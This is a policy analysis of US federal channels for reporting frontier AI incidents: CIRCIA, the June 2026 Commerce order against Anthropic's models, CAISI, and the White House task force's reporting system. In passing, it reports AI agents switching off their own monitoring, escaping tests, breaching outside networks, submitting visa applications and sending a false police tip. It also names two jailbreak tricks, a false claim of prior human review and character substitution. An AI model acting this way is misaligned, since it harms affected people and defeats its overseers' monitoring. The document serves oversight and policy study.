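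The U.S. Code sets two reporting deadlines. A covered organisation must report a covered cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and CISA may not shorten that period. An organisation that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours of making it. For example, a hospital that found ransomware on its computers at 9 a.m. on Monday and paid the attackers at noon on Tuesday would have to report the payment by noon on Wednesday and the attack by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

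The U.S. Code limits the reporting duty to organisations in a critical infrastructure sector and to "substantial" cyber incidents, but Congress left CISA to define both in its final rule. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, describes the version that CISA proposed in April 2024. It would cover any organisation in one of 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business under federal standards. It would also cover certain categories regardless of size, including hospitals, communications providers and some defence contractors. Frank Balonis of the software company Kiteworks put the total at about 316,000 organisations.

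The proposal would very probably cover large frontier developers. JD Supra lists information technology among the 16 sectors, and a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue would far exceed the federal size limits for software businesses. The proposal would also cover companies of any size that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government. A developer that crossed the state laws' computing threshold with little revenue and no federal customers might not be covered. CISA could narrow these definitions in the final rule.

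If the final rule resembles the proposal, CIRCIA would fill one of the largest gaps in the state laws. The proposal counts a substantial loss of confidentiality in an organisation's information systems as a substantial incident, so the theft of model weights would probably qualify even if nobody was hurt. In the example of weights stolen in March 2027, the developer confirmed the theft on a Monday and did not have to file an incident report with either state that week. Under the proposed rule, it would have had to report the theft to CISA by Thursday.

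CIRCIA would cover an agent's own misbehaviour less reliably, because the duty to report falls on the organisation that experiences an incident. If an agent broke into a hospital's network during a test, the hospital would have to report it. The developer could argue that its computers had worked normally and that it had experienced no incident. Yet the developer might be the only company that knew an AI agent was responsible. The same problem arises when state hackers use a model through ordinary paid accounts. Their victims may have to report the attacks, but the hackers have not compromised the developer's systems.

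Under the U.S. Code, if a company failed to report, CISA would first ask it for information. If the company did not respond adequately within 72 hours, CISA could issue a subpoena. If the company ignored the subpoena, CISA could refer the matter to the Attorney General for a civil lawsuit, and a court could then punish continued refusal as contempt. CISA could not itself fine the company. Another part of the U.S. Code requires CISA to take into account how hard it was to determine that a covered incident had occurred, which could matter to a developer still working out what its model had done.

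The U.S. Code exempts reports filed on time from public-records laws. Poireault reports that agencies could not use them as evidence in enforcement actions, though this protection would not cover the underlying facts or answers a company gave under subpoena. A federal contractor that failed to comply could also be suspended from government work. The proposed rule would require companies to keep logs and other records of an incident for two years.

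CIRCIA also requires any federal agency that receives a company's report of a cyber incident to pass it to CISA within 24 hours, according to the statute as CounselStack reproduces it. The agencies must write agreements on how they will do this and, under another section of the U.S. Code, publish them as far as practicable. The forwarding duty appears to begin only when the final rule takes effect. It would not bind Cal OES or New York's DFS, which could still decide whether to forward reports.

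Congress allowed for much of the delay since 2022. It gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another year and a half to finish it, according to a survey of reporting laws by the R Street Institute (2022), a think tank. CISA published its proposal on 4 April 2024, a few weeks late, then missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and later targets of May and September 2026. The rule reached the White House budget office for review on 1 October 2026, and Mascellino found it still pending on 10 November, four years and eight months after the law passed.

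The main dispute was over scope and cost. Many commenters asked CISA to cover fewer organisations, reduce the burden and align the rule with other federal reporting requirements. SC Media also cites scheduling problems linked to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. Without that alignment, a company in several regulated industries could have to report the same intrusion to several agencies on different deadlines.

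The White House review accounts for little of the delay, since it had lasted less than six weeks by 10 November. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October post by the law firm Wiley, notes that the budget office has often cleared final rules within a few weeks, and that companies can request meetings during the review to seek changes. Major federal rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so even a rule published in December 2026 would be unlikely to impose reporting deadlines before February 2027.

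### How Commerce took two models offline in June 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports that could threaten national security, usually by publishing lists of goods and technology that need an export licence. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

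Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning of Amazon's findings.

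Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign employees working in the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

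The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that it could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position.

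The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds. The first was a statute allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on exports that could reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, although the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown considers it novel to treat access to a model as an export, because BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was generally not an export if no technology or source code changed hands.

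Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that users might copy a model's abilities through distillation. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible, because some answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the case may end without a ruling on whether access is an export.

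Commerce first relaxed the order on 26 June by letting approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of those approved at any time. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

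Anthropic made several commitments, including to inform the government of malicious activity. It said it would notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. No statute requires those notices, and the commitment applies only to Anthropic. But Lutnick wrote that Commerce might reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, so the company has a strong reason to keep reporting. His letter set no public standard for what Anthropic must report, and Spencer Fane notes that it provided no hearing or appeal before Commerce imposes new controls.

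The episode shows that the federal government can force a model off the market within hours without any incident-reporting law. Based on published accounts, the jailbreak had harmed nobody and would not have counted as a critical safety incident under California law. The government learned of it because another company tested the model and the findings reached officials. If Anthropic alone had known of a more serious flaw, no export rule would have required it to tell the Commerce Department. The episode may make companies more reluctant to volunteer such information to the department.

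Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not required formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre, assesses model risks. Asked whether the government could compel other developers to cooperate with its voluntary testing framework, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

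### Regulators of consumers, investors and particular industries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for unfair or deceptive business practices. It can demand documents and testimony, and can order companies to answer questions about their business even when it does not suspect a violation. It could bring a case against a developer that advertised safeguards it did not have or misled customers about an incident. FTC rules require notice of some breaches of health and financial data, but none specifically cover AI incidents. Its cases often take months or years, so it is better placed to punish a developer afterwards than to stop an attack.

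The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates what companies tell investors. Under a rule it adopted in 2023, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The Attorney General can postpone disclosure that would seriously threaten national security or public safety. A public company such as Google's parent, Alphabet, might have to disclose a theft of model weights. It probably would not have to disclose that its AI agent broke into another business's systems, because the rule concerns harm to the company's own systems and information. Because the disclosures are public, they are a poor way to send the government sensitive technical details.

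The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more direct reporting system for medical devices. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to within 30 days of learning of it, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm to the public. The FDA can order a recall and withdraw a device's approval. If a hospital's diagnostic software used a frontier model and gave a wrong result that led to a patient's death, the software's manufacturer would have to report it, but the model's developer ordinarily would not unless it also made the device.

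Banks have the shortest deadline. Under a 2021 rule from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. Certain service providers must tell their bank customers as soon as possible about an incident likely to disrupt their services for four hours or more. A frontier developer whose model performed such a service could therefore have to tell the bank, which might then have to tell its regulator. The three agencies can examine banks, order them to correct unsafe practices and inspect some of their suppliers.

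### Which agency could act on which incident

The table applies these rules, as of early December 2026, to four kinds of incident. "Duty" means some company must notify the agency or, for the SEC, make a public disclosure. "Power only" means the agency could act or offer help but nobody has to notify it. The entries assume the developer is not working on a defence contract that adds another duty.

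| Agency | State-backed hackers use a model | A model enters an outside company's network during a test | A model helps with a biological attack | A model fails inside a regulated product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Power only | Power only, weaker if nobody intended the break-in | Power only | Neither, unless someone may have committed a crime |
| CISA | Power only, until CIRCIA takes effect for some victims | Power only, until CIRCIA takes effect for some victims | Neither | Neither, unless a cyberattack caused the failure |
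| NSA | Power only, through foreign intelligence | Neither, unless military or classified networks are affected | Power only, if the attackers are foreign | Neither |
| Commerce (BIS) | Power only, legally contested | Power only, untested | Power only, legally contested | Neither in most cases |
| FTC | Power only, if the developer misled customers or treated them unfairly | Power only, on the same condition | Power only, on the same condition | Power only, mainly for consumer products |
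| SEC | Duty on a public company whose systems suffer a material attack | Duty on a public company whose systems suffer a material intrusion | Neither under the cyber rule | Neither under the cyber rule, unless a material cyber incident is involved |
| FDA | Neither, unless a medical device is affected | Neither, unless a medical device is affected | Neither over the developer | Duty on the maker of a medical device, after a death or serious injury |
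| Banking agencies | Duty on a bank that suffers a serious incident | Duty on a bank that suffers a serious incident | Neither | Duty on a bank, if the failure seriously disrupts its systems |

The duties in the table fall mainly on victims and on companies that sell or use regulated products. They may not know that a model was involved. A bank could report an intrusion to its regulator within 36 hours and describe the attackers as unknown, while the developer already had the hackers' account details and a record of every instruction they gave the model. The bank's report might lead the FBI to the developer, but only after investigators had traced the attack to the model.

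No row lists a federal duty to report the biological attack. The FBI leads criminal investigations of bioterrorism and has staff trained for them, and health agencies would treat the sick and trace the outbreak. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must report thefts and losses to federal officials, but AI developers have no equivalent duty when someone asks a model how to make such a pathogen. If a developer closed the account of a user who seemed to be planning an attack, no general federal law would require the developer to call the FBI. California's 24-hour rule might not apply either, because the attack would not yet have hurt anyone.

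## What can the Commerce Department's AI testing centre do with a report?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. If a developer sent it an incident report, its staff could study the report, test the model with the developer's permission and tell other agencies what they found. They could not demand the company's logs, search its offices, take a model offline or impose a fine. No law requires anyone to send CAISI incident reports, and its published tasks do not include collecting them.

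### From safety institute to testing centre

The Biden administration created the centre within NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, presenting the change as a break with regulation "under the guise of national security", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The centre stayed in NIST and became industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. By October 2026 it had been renamed CAISSI.

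Congress has never passed a law establishing the centre, so a commerce secretary can rename or reorganise it without a vote. Its powers are limited because it is part of NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards and mostly leaves enforcement to others. Companies generally follow NIST's cybersecurity guidance by choice, or because a regulator or a contract requires it.

*Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official NIST page, lists tasks that include writing guidelines, signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also works on testing methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, so its staff have contacts in agencies that could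 act on a report. It is also meant to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Developers may find that reassuring, but it could make outsiders doubt that the centre would press a company hard after an incident.

### What the voluntary agreements provide

The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. Both companies had renegotiated their agreements by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed. SecureWorld concluded that every major American frontier lab was now taking part, although Meta was not among the five companies it named.

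An evaluation begins when a developer gives the centre access to a model, often before its public release. Sometimes the developer supplies a version with reduced safeguards, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. The testers then try to draw out dangerous abilities or defeat the safeguards, which is known as red-teaming, and share their findings with the developer. In earlier work with Anthropic, they found that a user could bypass protections by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in it. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. The developer decides whether to change a model and when to release it.

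The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, but few of the assessments are public. The model assessments in NIST's list of the centre's updates are mostly of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. The centre can test such models without their developers' help, so it could start work at once if it received a report that one of them had helped an attacker. To test a closed American model, it would first need the developer to provide access.

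None of the companies appears to have published the full text of its agreement. Public accounts describe access, testing and research, but mention no requirement that developers notify the centre of incidents. The renegotiated agreements might contain one, but outsiders cannot check. The clearest public promise, which Anthropic made after the June export controls, refers only to "appropriate government counterparts" and does not name CAISI.

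The form of the agreements also affects how well the centre could protect a report. NIST lists a cooperative research and development agreement between the centre and OpenMined, a non-profit. Federal law forbids agencies to disclose trade secrets and confidential business information that they obtain from a partner under such an agreement. If the five developers have the same type of agreement, a report they made as part of the joint work would be better protected from public-records requests than one they emailed to NIST on their own initiative. But the protection might not cover an account of what an agent did to another company's computers.

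### Money, staff and leadership

Congress allowed the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, so its budget did not grow as it took on more developers and more capable models.

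No official staff count appears to be public. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, called the centre "tiny". As a rough guide, if each employee cost $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The centre may also draw on staff elsewhere in NIST.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said the government struggled to recruit testing experts who could earn far more in industry. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who is sponsoring a bill to write the centre into law, said it needs nearly $100 million a year. The bill would authorise $20 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced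 by House Science* (2026). Obernolte withdrew two amendments, one to raise that figure to $100 million and one to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Congress has not settled next year's funding. The current stopgap expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

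The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration forced out Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, after four days in 2026 because of his ties to Anthropic. At the time, the administration was in a dispute with the company, which had refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews (2026), which cited Reuters. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

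Control of the centre has moved towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

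The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That may be true of its findings about particular models, but the centre still publishes guidance. It helped write the October guidance on control incidents and later released a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives someone attempting a harmful task. The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

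### What NIST has done about AI incidents

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave NIST its main assignment on AI incidents. It told NIST, including CAISI, to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards, response frameworks and incident response teams' technical equipment would take account of AI (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*, slides by two NIST staff members). The plan's example of such equipment was the "fly-away kit", a portable set of tools that responders carry to the site of an incident. The instruction covers preparation and does not tell NIST to collect reports or send out responders.

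NIST's workshop of 14 May 2026 drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. Raunak and Cihon opened it by proposing two categories of incident:

- In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone attacks an AI system. Examples are stealing a model, corrupting its training data or hiding commands in the material it reads.
- In an AI-induced incident, the use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. Examples are a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one that fails while running critical infrastructure.

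They proposed updating existing cybersecurity practices for the first category and writing new recommendations for the second, concentrating on threats to national security and public safety. Their working definition of an AI-induced incident required actual harm, so it would have excluded a case where an agent switched off its own monitoring but harmed nobody. The federal definition of a control incident, published five months later, covers such a case.

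Several speakers discussed evidence, which largely determines what anyone can learn from a report. In his abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike described AI infrastructure as short-lived and "often unlogged". Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, another security company, warned that an investigation can fail if nobody recorded, before the incident, the conditions needed to reproduce an agent's behaviour. The same instruction can produce different actions on different runs, so investigators may need the exact model version, its settings, the tools it could use and everything it read. The "short and plain statement" that California requires would contain almost none of this.

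Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute compared records of AI incidents with those in aviation and cybersecurity, and found that the AI records often relied on second-hand accounts and lacked detail about the systems involved. Turri's recommendations included a federal database with mandatory disclosure and confidential reporting. NIST could build such a database, but only Congress could give the agency a general power to make companies contribute.

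NIST published its account of the workshop, Internal Report 8621, on 2 November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin summarising the report, participants discussed gaps in preparedness and response, and who should do what after an incident. The future work it lists includes:

- updating NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incident response, Special Publication 800-61;
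- exploring new resources to help model developers prepare;
- improving monitoring and the collection of evidence;
- sharing information about incidents;
- clarifying responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users.

The last item reflects how companies divide up an AI product. Suppose a hospital uses a scheduling agent that a software firm built on a frontier developer's model, and the agent deletes patient records. The hospital knows about the damage, the software firm knows which tools the agent could use, and the developer may have the record of the model's output. Each could reasonably expect one of the others to report the incident. Even if the three agreed on who should report it, they could not learn from NIST's list of future work which federal office to contact.

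### Should CAISI be the first to receive a report?

Suppose a developer finds that one of its unreleased agents disabled its own monitoring during a programming test. Nobody was harmed, and the company concludes that the incident falls below California's reporting threshold. If it told CAISI anyway, the centre's staff could ask for access to the model and try to reproduce the behaviour. They could also ask the other four developers with agreements to look for it, and add a warning to their guidance. The FBI would probably have no crime to investigate, and a report to CISA would reach specialists in network intrusions. CAISI has the most relevant skills in the federal government for an event like this.

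Aviation is the usual precedent for reporting to a body that cannot punish. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which has no power over their licences. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend licences, has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except when they concern crimes or accidents. Developers might likewise disclose more to engineers at NIST than to prosecutors.

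However, the aviation system depends on that written promise as well as on NASA's lack of power, and CAISI offers no equivalent. No published rule prevents its staff from passing a developer's report to the FBI or to BIS, the Commerce bureau that forced Anthropic's models offline in June. BIS and the centre answer to the same secretary, so a company that admitted to CAISI that a jailbreak worked might reasonably fear an export order. The shift of control to the White House gives companies more reason to worry, especially those on bad terms with the administration. A developer whose agent broke into someone else's network could not count on its report staying within the centre either, because CIRCIA's forwarding duty will bind NIST once the final rule takes effect.

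CAISI is also poorly suited to incidents that require action within hours. If a foreign intelligence service had stolen a model's weights, the developer would need the FBI and perhaps CISA. Reporting to CAISI first would add a step, as reporting to a state office does. The centre leads unclassified evaluations, so it may be unable to discuss the relevant intelligence with the developer. Its staff could still help the FBI afterwards by estimating what the thieves could do with the model.

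Voluntary reporting also limits what the centre can learn. A developer that fears embarrassment can choose not to report to CAISI, and a company without an agreement may have no contact there. As with California's figures, a small number of reports would not show how many incidents had happened. The centre would therefore be better able to study individual failures than to count them or notice that several companies had the same problem.

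Congress has already given NIST compulsory powers without making it a regulator. The National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of the World Trade Center, lets NIST send teams to investigate building failures. The teams can enter a site and subpoena evidence, but they may not assign blame, and nobody can use their reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Similar powers would let CAISI find out what happened after a serious AI incident even if the developer did not want to disclose it. They would not let it stop an incident in progress, and investigations on that scale would quickly exhaust a budget of $10 million.

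## What reporting channel has the White House set up?

In October 2026 the White House told AI developers to report incidents without delay and assigned a Pentagon official to build a system to receive the reports. The same week, three federal agencies published guidance that encourages developers to notify the government. These measures are voluntary and no statute backs them, but the official in charge of the new system has threatened to use export controls and other powers against companies that do not cooperate.

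### From the June order to the October demand

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare. Early access lets officials examine a model's capabilities, but it does not inform them of incidents that have already happened.

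The White House has kept the framework secret. Axios' *Scoop*, a September article on its contents, reports that officials shared a draft with selected companies, received their edits and presented the final version at a meeting in early August. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so companies have largely relied on memory. According to the article's sources, the final version contained no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face in July, before the meeting.

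That finding concerns only public reporting. The framework might provide for confidential notices to officials, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. The sources told Axios that the framework also left open how companies should approach the government, who would review their models and which models it covered. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies they would know when they were making one. If a reporting rule used the same definition, each company could decide for itself whether the rule applied. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

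In September, Trump and AI company leaders signed a one-page accord on super intelligence. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk as signatories. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord sets no penalties or timeline, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, after meeting company leaders the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Stan notes that the task force has no statutory authority or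 budget and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It can ask companies for reports and push agencies to act, but it cannot issue subpoenas or fines in its own name.

Within days, the task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and to move quickly to remedy any harm, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its models had submitted visa applications on a live State Department website during a test. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's leaders as saying they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

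The quoted warning leaves unclear when a delay begins. Hoefer describes another case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October, days or perhaps two weeks after detection but more than two months after the event. The police criticised the company for the delay. New York's reasonable-belief rule settles when a delay begins for reports to DFS, but companies told to report "immediately" must guess whether officials will count from the event or from its detection.

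Developers can only report incidents they notice. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in test environments. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from tests over the summer. If the true number is close to that, most of the escapes were never reported to the government.

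### Emil Michael's early-warning system

The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October, adopted a charter and put Michael, one of its vice chairs, in charge of the reporting system. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan.

That list is much broader than the state definitions of a critical safety incident. A company could report a jailbreak or a theft of weights before anyone was hurt, and that early warning could be very useful. For example, if a jailbreak worked against one company's model, officials could ask other developers to check theirs before criminals tried it.

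But users find jailbreaks all the time, and most are trivial. Without a threshold, a company could report hundreds a month or decide that none was worth mentioning. The commitment Anthropic made after the June export-control order covers only "significant" jailbreaks, and the company judges which ones qualify. Michael will need a written test of severity if he wants reports from different companies to be comparable.

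The task force has 120 days from the charter's adoption, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. That deadline applies to its work as a whole, so the reporting system could be ready earlier or could still be a proposal then. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, which suggests that officials expect to begin with a voluntary system. The workshop report that NIST published in November concerned the agency's own guidelines and did not set out a design for Michael's system.

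New York's reporting duty will have been in force for about six weeks by mid-February, so large developers will have written procedures for notifying DFS and Cal OES before they know what Michael wants, unless he publishes his design early. They could easily add a federal form that required the same facts as the state reports, plus technical details, but a form with its own definitions would give their lawyers another set of categories to apply during an emergency.

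Where Michael puts the system could also affect companies' legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, for as long as Congress renews it, protects companies from lawsuits over threat information they share. When they share it with the federal government, they generally have to use the Department of Homeland Security's process to get that protection. The act lets the President add a second process at another agency, but not at the Defense Department or the NSA. A developer that sent details of an intrusion straight to the Pentagon might therefore lose protection that it would have had by sending them to CISA. Michael could avoid the problem by having CISA run the intake and pass reports to his office.

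Public access would also depend on which office holds the reports. In Meyer v. Bush (1993), a federal appeals court held that a presidential task force of senior officials was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, because it lacked substantial authority independent of the President. Reports held only by the Super Intelligence Force might fall outside the act for the same reason. Copies at the Pentagon or the NSA would be agency records, subject to the act and its exemptions. Companies may prefer that only the Super Intelligence Force hold their reports, but that would make it harder for journalists and Congress to learn how many reports had arrived and what officials did with them.

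### What the October guidance says about reporting

On 16 October, the day after Michael received his assignment, NIST, the NSA and CISA published joint guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Its ten practices are grouped into five stages. The last stage, "Report", has three practices, which are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

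If an agent breaks into another organisation's network, the victim needs to hear from the developer first so it can contain the damage. Federal agencies need enough detail to warn others, and the public account can come later and include less detail. The guidance also recommends that companies prepare by rehearsing reporting in drills and setting up a channel for outsiders to report trouble caused by the companies' agents.

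Hoefer describes the guidance's channels for sharing information about control incidents and near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. Including near-misses goes well beyond any duty in state law. A company must still decide which agency to call first, or call all three. The FBI did not co-write the guidance, so a developer that suspected a crime would have to contact the bureau separately.

Each company also has wide discretion over whether an event is serious enough to report. The guidance says that some practices may apply only above a certain severity, but it lists severity scores among areas for future work. For now, it advises organisations to set their own criteria and scores for incidents and near-misses. Two developers could therefore see the same behaviour from their agents and disagree about whether to notify anyone, and the agencies could mistake the difference in scoring for a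 difference in safety.

The NSA's press release on the guidance adds to the uncertainty by describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). The guidance requires no outside impact. An agent that switched off its monitoring inside a sealed test environment would qualify under the guidance but might not under the press release. Companies should follow the guidance because it contains the formal definition, but a lawyer looking for a reason not to report could cite the press release.

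According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls for developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. Developers that did so would have far more to tell the government than California requires. Because this work takes time, a first notice within hours and a fuller account weeks later would serve officials better than a complete report that arrived after the danger had passed.

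The same detail makes a report risky for the company. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, would be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Voluntary guidance from agencies cannot create an exemption from public-records law or immunity from lawsuits. A developer would have to rely on existing protections, which fit reports of intrusions better than reports of misbehaving agents.

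The NSA says the three agencies "strongly encourage" all organisations using super intelligence to adopt the practices. The practices may apply to businesses that deploy AI agents as well as to developers, but neither group faces a penalty for ignoring them.

The table compares the guidance with the system Michael is to build.

| | Michael's early-warning system | Joint guidance of 16 October |
|---|---|---|
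| Events covered | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | Control incidents and near-misses |
| Jailbreak by a hostile user | Included | Not in itself a control incident |
| Agent misbehaves with no outside victim | Possibly, as an "other" problem | Included |
| Recipient | "The government", in the October accounts | NIST, the NSA and CISA |
| Legal duty to report | None | None |
| Threat behind it | Export controls and other executive powers | None of its own |

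The two systems could fit together if Michael adopted the guidance's definitions for agents that misbehave and added separate ones for jailbreaks and attacks on developers. If he wrote all the definitions himself, developers would have to work out whether an event belonged in both systems.

### What happens to a company that stays silent?

In an October interview with The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael said he would use executive powers, including export controls, to check AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. He does not control those powers himself. The Commerce Department issues export controls through BIS, so Michael would need the Commerce Secretary or the President to agree. No Commerce official is among the task force's four leaders, but the task force answers directly to Trump, so getting that agreement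 may not be difficult.

The threat is credible because Commerce's June order against Anthropic worked within hours, and no court ruled on its legality before access returned. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A developer could probably still bring a constitutional claim or argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority, but it might lose weeks of revenue before a judge considered its case.

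Export controls are an awkward punishment for late reporting because they restrict foreigners' access to technology that could threaten national security. Commerce could argue that a dangerous model needed tighter control if its developer had hidden the model's theft, but it would have a much harder time explaining why foreign customers should lose access because a developer waited a month to disclose that an agent had sent a false police tip.

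A jailbreak prompted the June order, so a company that finds one today risks an order if it reports the jailbreak, and also if it hides it and officials find out. Its decision will depend partly on how likely they are to find out. Early disclosure is safer when an agent breaks into another business, because the victim may well complain. But only employees may know when an agent misbehaves inside the developer's own computers, so Michael's threat is weakest for internal incidents and near-misses, where an early warning could do the most good.

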